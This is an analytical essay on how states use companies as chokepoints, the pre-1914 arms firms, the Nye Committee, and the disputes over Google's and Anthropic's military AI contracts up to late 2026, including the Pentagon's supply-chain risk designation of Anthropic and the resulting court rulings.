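Gilpin explained why companies serve powerful states, but said less about how a state can use a company against a third country that has no direct dealings with it. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how in *Weaponised interdependence*.

Unplanned networks tend to develop hubs. A newcomer gains most by connecting to a well-connected member, because that member gives access to everyone else. Large hubs attract still more members because they are also cheaper to run and their operators learn more from the traffic. Once everyone uses the same hub, leaving makes sense only if many others leave at the same time.

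SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, grew in this way. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The internet also became centralised, although its designers meant it to route around blockages. About 300 cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents.

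A state with physical or legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The companies that built the hub wanted efficiency or a monopoly, but they unintentionally gave governments a tool to use against other states.

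A state can use a hub on its territory only if it also has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. SWIFT has always had its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could direct SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States could collect enormous amounts of foreign data from its internet companies, but it had no comparable legal means of making them cut other countries off. These differences are evidence for the theory, because the size of the American economy cannot explain why Washington could both collect data and cut countries off in finance, but could only collect data online.

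Similarly, a state may be able to watch an AI firm's customers without having much power to cut them off from AI. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what customers ask, so its home state may be able to find out too. But cutting a customer off matters less if several other suppliers sell something nearly as good. Farrell and Newman make the same point about oil, which has too many sellers to give any state a single point of control.

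Targeted states eventually react, and they can leave the network, build a replacement or look for a hub of their own. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American components in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Russia looked for other payment systems after Western politicians threatened to exclude it from SWIFT in 2014. Farrell and Newman think the greater danger to American power would come from allies, because European countries control more of the important hubs and could more easily set up alternatives.

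When a cut-off pushes a rival into building up its own suppliers, both sides also have less to lose from a later break.

### When the target has chokepoints too

In 2019 Farrell and Newman treated the United States as the state best placed to do all this. They revised that view in *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The essay starts from the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China that June. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in products from cars to missiles, and the United States eased some of its own threats in return for supplies. Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States was discovering what it is like to be treated as it had treated others.

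Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argues that a state needs a near-monopoly, not just a large market share, to have a chokepoint. The dollar is involved in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. By this standard, very few companies give their home state a chokepoint, and an AI model developer with several close competitors does not.

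If both sides have a chokepoint, each can retaliate, and the result could resemble nuclear deterrence. Governments would show some restraint because they feared each other's controls, not because any company was independent. The balance would last only until one side found another supplier, and both have reason to look for one.

Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025) explains why Washington had been willing to provoke China. Officials believed that AI as capable as a person was close, that whoever built it first would gain a lasting lead, and that US control over chips could keep China from building it. If they were right, it hardly mattered that China would eventually make its own chips. Farrell doubted that such AI was near. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, which weakens that part of his case. But the officials' reasoning also requires a lead of a few years to become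 permanent, and the arrival of very capable AI would not settle whether it would.

### Competence and control

A government that can give a company orders may make the company less capable by doing so. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) presents a theory of this problem. The state wants its contractors to be both highly skilled and obedient. Contractors are most inventive when left alone, but then they may refuse to build a weapon, or may sell what they have built to a rival. Strict rules prevent some of that but also drive away some of the talent. The state sees both refusals and sales to rivals as failures of control, so a government that tightens control to stop such sales will probably also be less tolerant of refusals.

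Johansen and Kruck describe four modes of control:

- *Collaborative capacity-building*: the state and companies pool money and expertise, and companies cooperate because they want the partnership to continue.
- *Soft regulation*: the state buys from companies and leaves them to write voluntary codes that it doesn't enforce.
- *Centralised capacity-building*: the state develops the technology itself so that it no longer needs the companies.
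- *Hard regulation*: the state relies on companies but binds them with precise rules, and monitors and punishes them.

They argue that a government's choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how strong the rivalry between states is. Companies' expertise is harder to replace when the technology changes fast, and governments find it harder to accept companies' independence when rivalry is strong.

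| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | Collaborative capacity-building | Centralised capacity-building |
| Rapid technological change | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

They test this on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, AI was progressing slowly, and the Pentagon's research agency worked alongside universities and companies. From 2000 AI improved faster while few in Washington saw China as a military threat, so the government let companies lead. As a result, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in a modernisation programme that it eventually cancelled. By 2015 American defence spending was only 3.7 times China's. The Pentagon tried to build its own AI capacity but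 struggled to hire people because companies paid better. In the early 2020s AI was progressing rapidly and rivalry with China was strong. The government bought more from private companies and also imposed more rules on them, including a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

The chip ban is good evidence for Gilpin's view, since the government imposed it over American producers' objections. Party politics doesn't explain the changes in policy well either. Light regulation continued from George W. Bush into Barack Obama's first term, and the government's attempt to build its own capacity peaked under Donald Trump, a Republican.

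However, this fit is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the theory has four categories and the evidence covers only one country, with one period for each category. The fit also depends heavily on the claim that technical change slowed in the later 2010s, and the evidence for that is largely a plateau in patents. Johansen and Kruck report that the computing power used in training doubled every 3.4 months in the early 2020s. But OpenAI had published the same rate in 2018 for the years since 2012, which include much of the supposedly slow period.

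Both pressures have remained strong since, so the prediction for 2025 and 2026 is hard regulation. The Pentagon's exclusion of the AI company Anthropic in 2026 is at least the kind of punishment this prediction implies. Johansen and Kruck do not expect hard regulation to last, because each mode disappoints the government in some way and so leads to another reform.

### The armour makers before 1914

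The companies that made guns and armour plate before the First World War are a historical test case. They sold in many countries and shared technology across borders, and their home states then fought each other.

Around 1890 the American inventor Hayward Harvey developed a way to harden the face of a steel plate while leaving the back tough enough not to crack. Armour makers including Vickers in Britain, Krupp in Germany, Schneider in France and Carnegie in the United States pooled the rights to it in the Harvey United Steel Company, which was based in Britain and chaired by Albert Vickers. Krupp soon improved on Harvey's process and licensed its version to the others. By 1897 Britain was building the Canopus class of battleships with the new German armour.

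The pool spread technology between countries as a leak from an AI firm would, but through contracts between the companies rather than theft. Germany lost its lead in armour within a few years. Governments accepted this because they wanted the best plate for their own ships. The pool did not slow the naval race. Once every navy could buy similar armour, a state that wanted an advantage had to build bigger ships or more of them.

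Firms also sold finished weapons to rival states. Vickers built the battleship *Mikasa*, which led the Japanese fleet against Russia in 1905, and began building the cruiser *Rurik* for Russia the same year. Bethlehem Iron, another American armour maker, sold plate to Russia in the 1890s for less than half what it charged the US Navy. Direct military trade between Britain and Germany, though, was mainly in knowledge, through licences, and neither country bought battleships from the other's yards.

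### Mulliner and the naval scare of 1909

Critics of the arms trade often cite Herbert Mulliner, the managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works. From 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make heavy guns and their mountings, which took longer to produce than most other parts of a battleship. His company made the same products and was short of orders. In March 1909 he put his case to ministers in person.

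The government told Parliament that month that Germany might have seventeen modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. Germany actually had nine in service by then. The Admiralty had asked for six new ships, and some ministers wanted only four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", Britain ordered eight.

Mulliner had an obvious interest in the scare, but he did not create it alone. The Admiralty had other information about German shipyards, and Germany had placed contracts for two ships ahead of schedule. His case is also not good evidence against multinationals in particular, because a purely national supplier had just as much reason to exaggerate the German threat. British shipbuilders owned the Coventry works, and its main prospective customer was the British government.

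A German case fits the charge better. In 1907 the Berlin company Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken wrote to ask its agent in Paris to place a report in *Le Figaro* that France was speeding up its machine-gun purchases. The company hoped the report would bring it orders from the German army. The socialist deputy Karl Liebknecht read the letter out in the Reichstag in 1913. The company's connection in Paris gave it a way to alarm its own government that a purely national supplier would have lacked.

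### August 1914

The Harvey company had closed before war broke out because its patents were running out. The other ties ended quickly. Each company worked for its own government, and in histories of the July crisis, none of them plays a significant part in restraining a government.

Property stayed where it was when the First World War began. The British companies Vickers and Armstrong controlled the Whitehead torpedo works at Fiume, in Austria-Hungary, which then made torpedoes for Britain's enemies. Belgian gunners at Liège fired Krupp guns at the German army. The British government seized two battleships that British yards had built for the Ottoman Empire, without giving the yards a say. The Nobel Dynamite Trust, which owned explosives companies in both Britain and Germany, was more deeply integrated than the armour makers, but its shareholders divided it along national lines during the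 war.

Krupp later claimed royalties on shell fuses that Vickers had made under a Krupp licence during the war, and Vickers settled for much less than Krupp had asked. The contract had survived the war, but it had not affected whether Vickers made fuses for use against Germans.

Britain's most useful hubs were in communications. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Nicholas Lambert, who describes how Britain planned to disrupt enemy economies by using its near monopoly of the communications that world trade relied on. Heidi Tworek has shown that Germany tried to escape this dependence by developing wireless. At the start of the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's undersea cables to the Atlantic. Arms makers mattered less as a chokepoint because every great power had made sure to have its own.

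### How far did the firms drive the race?

Most historians think governments did more than arms companies to drive the arms build-up. Clive Trebilcock argued in 1970 that critics had exaggerated the British arms companies' power over the state. David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996) attributes the build-up mainly to the great powers' reactions to diplomatic crises and to each other's armies. In *Rulers, Guns, and Money* (2007), Jonathan Grant studied the export trade and found that the buying countries' politics shaped demand more than foreign salesmen did.

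There is also a case that arms companies can intensify military competition. Krupp helped to finance the German Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, and the historian Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that industrial interests were central to German naval policy. William McNeill, in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), described a loop in which naval officers asked private companies for better weapons, the companies invested in making them, and politicians then had to keep the factories busy. This loop doesn't require a conspiracy or even a company that wants war, and it works just as well with national companies as with multinational ones.

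The comparison with AI firms is imperfect. Navies were the only customers for battleship armour, so its makers could hardly refuse them, while most AI companies earn most of their revenue from civilians and can afford to lose a military contract. But a company that sells access to a model on its own servers is more useful to its home state than Krupp or Vickers was, because it can withdraw that access overnight, whereas a licence could not be taken back once sold.

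### What the Nye Committee established

Americans returned to these questions in the 1930s, when many had come to regret entering the First World War. In 1934 the Senate set up a committee, led by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the munitions industry. The committee questioned more than 200 witnesses over two years and could demand company records.

The Nye Committee, a US Senate inquiry into the arms industry in the 1930s, found that American companies had bribed foreign officials to win contracts and that shipbuilders had colluded over bids for the US Navy. Electric Boat, an American submarine maker, had shared patents with Vickers and divided up foreign markets with it. Some salesmen had sold to both sides in a dispute and used each sale to encourage the next. This is strong evidence that companies had sometimes intensified rivalries between smaller states.

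The committee did not find that arms makers had conspired to bring the United States into the First World War, although much of the public believed it had. It conceded in its report that the evidence did not show that munitions makers were the sole cause of any war. It also had much better access to American companies than to European ones, so it could say little about who had driven the arms race between Britain and Germany.

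The senators disagreed about the remedy along lines similar to those Johansen and Kruck describe. Four of the seven wanted the government to take over most arms production, and the other three preferred strict regulation. Congress never nationalised the industry, but the Neutrality Act of 1935 required arms manufacturers to register with the government and obtain a licence for each export.

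## Google: staff protest and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google earns nearly all its money from civilian customers, so it can refuse a military customer more easily than the armour makers of 1914 could. In 2018 it gave up a Pentagon contract because its employees objected, and this became the standard example of an AI company refusing its own government. In 2026 Google signed a military contract even though employees objected again.

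### Project Maven and the pledge of 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied AI that detected objects in the footage. The company described the work as non-offensive, but analysts could use the results to find targets. Most employees learned of the contract in early 2018. Roughly 4,000 signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

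The petitioners wrote that Google should stay out of the business of war and warned that the contract would damage its brand and make hiring harder. Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, but the petitioners thought Google had more to lose because billions of people used its products directly.

Management announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract, which lapsed in March 2019. Also in June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles in which it pledged not to develop weapons, other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October 2018 Google cited the pledge when it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, although it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

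There is little evidence that Google's foreign business contributed to any of this. The petitioners mentioned users around the world, but no foreign government or large foreign customer is known to have pressed Google to withdraw, and the best-known organisers worked in the United States. A supplier with the same engineers but no foreign business might also have withdrawn.

Google's foreign ties mattered more in the backlash. It had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, and in March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, told senators that its work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google's business in China made it harder to defend, because critics could now accuse it of refusing to work with its own country's military while helping a rival's. A Google engineer later stole AI trade secrets while working for Chinese companies.

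### How Google returned to military work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. A blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". This is close to Dafoe's 2018 prediction that security concerns would come to outweigh economic ones. But Google also had a commercial reason to drop the pledge, since the Pentagon was about to spend much more on AI.

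In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for all its personnel that used Google's Gemini model. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In March 2026 Google added agents that could summarise meetings and build budgets. The platform and its agents ran on unclassified networks, but the Pentagon was already negotiating with Google over classified ones.

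Google did turn down one project in this period. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders steer swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was withdrawing. It cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. So the company could still refuse work that was plainly on a weapon, even without the pledge or a public campaign by staff. The withdrawal probably had little effect on the Pentagon, because prize contests are designed to have several entrants.

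### The agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 about 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, for both moral and practical reasons. The Pentagon cuts its classified networks off from the public internet, so they argued that Google would not be able to see what users asked its models or what they did with the answers. Google would then have to trust the Pentagon to follow any limits in a contract.

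Google confirmed the next day that it had signed. The Pentagon gets access through an API, an interface that lets its own software send requests to Google's models. Journalists have reported four main terms:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The models "should not be used for" autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" human supervision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States.
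- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters, which make a model decline certain requests, when the government asks.

The second term has little force as a limit. "Should not" is advice, and the contract does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so Google obtained little that the Pentagon had not already promised, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive. The word "lawful" does not exclude lethal autonomous weapons either, because no law prohibits the US military from using them, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth.

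The term on filters may matter most, because on a network that Google cannot monitor, a model's own refusals are the only limit that works without anyone watching. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that Google must remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought Google's terms were more permissive, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of any of these agreements beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

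Google defended the deal in a statement to the Washington Examiner, printed in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It called API access to its commercial models on standard terms a responsible way to support national security, and listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance among the uses. A reasonable case for this position is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. Even a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because terms that Google accepts for today's models will be hard to tighten for better ones.

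### DeepMind's staff in London

The London staff of Google DeepMind are the best test of whether a workforce abroad can restrain a company's home state. Google bought DeepMind, a British laboratory, in 2014, reportedly after promising its founders that their technology would not be used for military purposes. DeepMind is still based in London and builds Gemini, the model the Pentagon uses. Its London employees work under British labour law, and many are not American.

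However, Britain is an ally of the United States, and the commercial peace depends on ties between states that might fight each other. American leaders have no reason to fear losing DeepMind in a war with China. If the London staff restrain the Pentagon, it will be because they have moral objections and scarce skills.

In early May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. The union and its partner, Unite, would represent roughly 1,000 people. Only union members took part, so the result is weak evidence of how all of those people would vote. Google made the same point to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, saying that "there has been no vote to unionize".

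The staff want Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries. They are asking it to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. The demand about Israel concerns Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from denying services to particular parts of the Israeli government.

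Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could agree to extend them. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). On 1 December 2026 staff were still waiting for a ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published in a newsletter from the Worker Agency, a labour advocacy firm, reported that the unit had grown to 1,200 people by then and that organisers hoped more than half would vote.

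Even a large union victory might not affect the Pentagon contract. Under British law, compulsory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, and Steinhorn reports that management is relying on this to keep military contracts out of negotiations. Of the union's demands, the right to refuse a project most resembles an ordinary term of employment, so it may be the easiest to win. But that right is better suited to a project like Maven, which needed engineers to build something for the military. The Pentagon now buys the same Gemini that DeepMind builds for everyone else, so even employees who never work on a military project improve the product it buys. To affect the contract, staff would have to stop working on Gemini itself, and the union's campaign includes plans for such "research strikes".

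The London staff have already changed how Google treats its critics, though the changes do not affect what the Pentagon may do with Gemini. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer at DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October and publicised a clause in her contract that forbade her from ever disparaging the company. In early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company. Google also let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions access to workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

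### Why staff lost leverage

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and came from making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. On this account, a company drops a contract when the damage it expects from unrest, in lost staff and reputation, exceeds the value of the contract plus any penalty for refusing. In 2018 Google's Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, and the government did not punish the company for dropping it. By 2026 the contracts and the penalty were both much larger, and employees' threat to leave was weaker.

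The labour market accounts for part of this. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had made it harder to organise, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. In July 2026, 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That was more than four times the number who had signed the letter on classified work by early May. DeepMind's researchers are in a stronger position because few people can do their jobs. Steinhorn's sources said the laboratory had not laid anyone off in years.

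Management had also learned from the Maven protests. According to Laura Nolan, it closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Liguori told Breese that managers deleted links she posted to articles on Nimbus if they contained the word "genocide". Many employees had not heard of the Pentagon deal because Google never clearly announced it. A third of those who signed the April letter withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

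Consistent with this account, the share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent in 2018 to about half of one per cent in 2026, even counting the thousand or so who had signed by early May. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and more than twice as many by 2026.

The political climate had also changed by 2026. The Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic from defence work for insisting on limits, so Google's managers knew that Google might lose such work too if it refused. They could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Refusing would have made Google stand out, as staying in Maven would have in 2018.

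It is less clear whether AI workers became more willing to do military work. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found that they overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. A 2020 survey of American AI professionals by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects and were more willing to work on them when the purpose was humanitarian. So even shortly after Maven, AI workers mainly opposed weapons work, and a contract for a general-purpose model is harder to organise against than one for drone video. Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and today's models, so they don't measure how opinion has changed since.

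Some employees still leave in protest. Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* in July 2026 that Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal after spending two months trying to prevent it. But a single resignation threatens Google much less than the protest it faced in 2018.

### Did the 2018 refusal weaken the US military?

On one view, Google's withdrawal from Maven changed almost nothing. Palantir, an American data company that had sought defence work from its early years, took over the project and expanded it into a much larger system that combines data from many sources. The US military used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco reported that an Army unit using Maven could do targeting work with about 20 people that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of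 Iraq. The Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with funding for several years.

The Next Web values Palantir's Maven work at $13 billion. That figure is uncertain, because the Pentagon had capped Palantir's main Maven contract at about $1.3 billion in May 2025. Even $1.3 billion is more than a hundred times the value of Google's contract.

The other answer is that Google's refusal delayed the Pentagon and denied it talent. Google probably had the strongest AI research staff in the world in 2018, and Palantir was better at combining data than at inventing new AI. Google's sales staff had expected the Maven work to grow to $250 million a year, according to internal emails that leaked in 2018. The pledge kept Google from developing weapons for almost seven years, and nobody knows what it would have built otherwise. On this view, Maven's later growth shows that the Pentagon eventually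 got a good system, but not that it got one as soon as it would have with Google.

No public data compare Maven's performance before and after Google left, so we can only guess how long any delay lasted. The first answer is more convincing for Maven, since the Pentagon found a willing replacement and greatly expanded the programme. The second is more plausible for advanced research, where Google was harder to replace. But if Scharre is right that the US military is at least five years behind the AI frontier, it could not have used much of that research at the time.

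A refusal by Google now would probably matter even less. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. If the London staff forced Google out, the Pentagon would have to replace Gemini in its daily work, but it already has other suppliers under contract.

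There is no sign that China slowed its military AI work after Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018. It had little reason to, because Google's promise was to its employees, and the Pentagon continued the project without making any commitment of its own.

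## Anthropic: a supplier's limits and the Pentagon's response

Google kept its classified work with the Pentagon by accepting terms that placed almost no limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI. Two months earlier, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had refused similar terms, and the Pentagon excluded it. Both sides then had to explain themselves in court, so this dispute is much better documented than Google's agreement.

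### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

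Anthropic set these limits in its policy but had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a contractor or the press. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as dangerous at first. While they were in force, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance.

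In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that later launched with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the supplier's own limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include such a clause in every contract for AI services.

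The clause matters only for uses that the law permits, such as autonomous weapons, or has not yet been updated to address. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

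### From negotiation to exclusion

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 to March 2026. Two episodes made the Pentagon wary. Michael later testified that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode still made him doubt whether the software would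 keep working.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would issue a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier from defence systems as a danger to national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a government would be unlikely to force a company to supply software that it expected the company to sabotage.

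Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to comply. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by about the start of September. Washington had previously used such designations only against companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

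On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael was still pursuing a deal and emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
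| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied a law that Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by hostile powers. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining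 argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Michael based largely on what the company had told the press.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling, in case No. 26-1049, matters more to other AI companies because it depends on how developers make models. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do what its user needs. The judges held that the law doesn't require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they noted Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once kept it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of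 Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. On this reasoning, a supplier's power over its model is a security risk, and the president and the secretary decide how much of that risk to accept.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had kept expanding its business with Anthropic although the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause, according to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin stressed that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and punished Anthropic the day after Amodei criticised its position in public. Timing alone cannot settle this, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Lin's stronger evidence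 is Michael's memorandum, which gives Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate, deceptive subversion because the 2018 law lists it beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic, however, had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced the company would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

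Every AI developer shapes its models in training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't remove the risk, since a company could sign it and still train a restriction into its next model. The government's lawyers raised this possibility in California, and Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by signing. The government can answer that a company that has openly refused the clause is more likely to train in such a restriction. That is plausible, but the designation then depends on trust in one company rather than on anything technical.

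The rulings conflict less than they seem to, since the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the designation under the 2018 law is enough to keep Claude out of the defence systems it covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

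### Who should set the limits?

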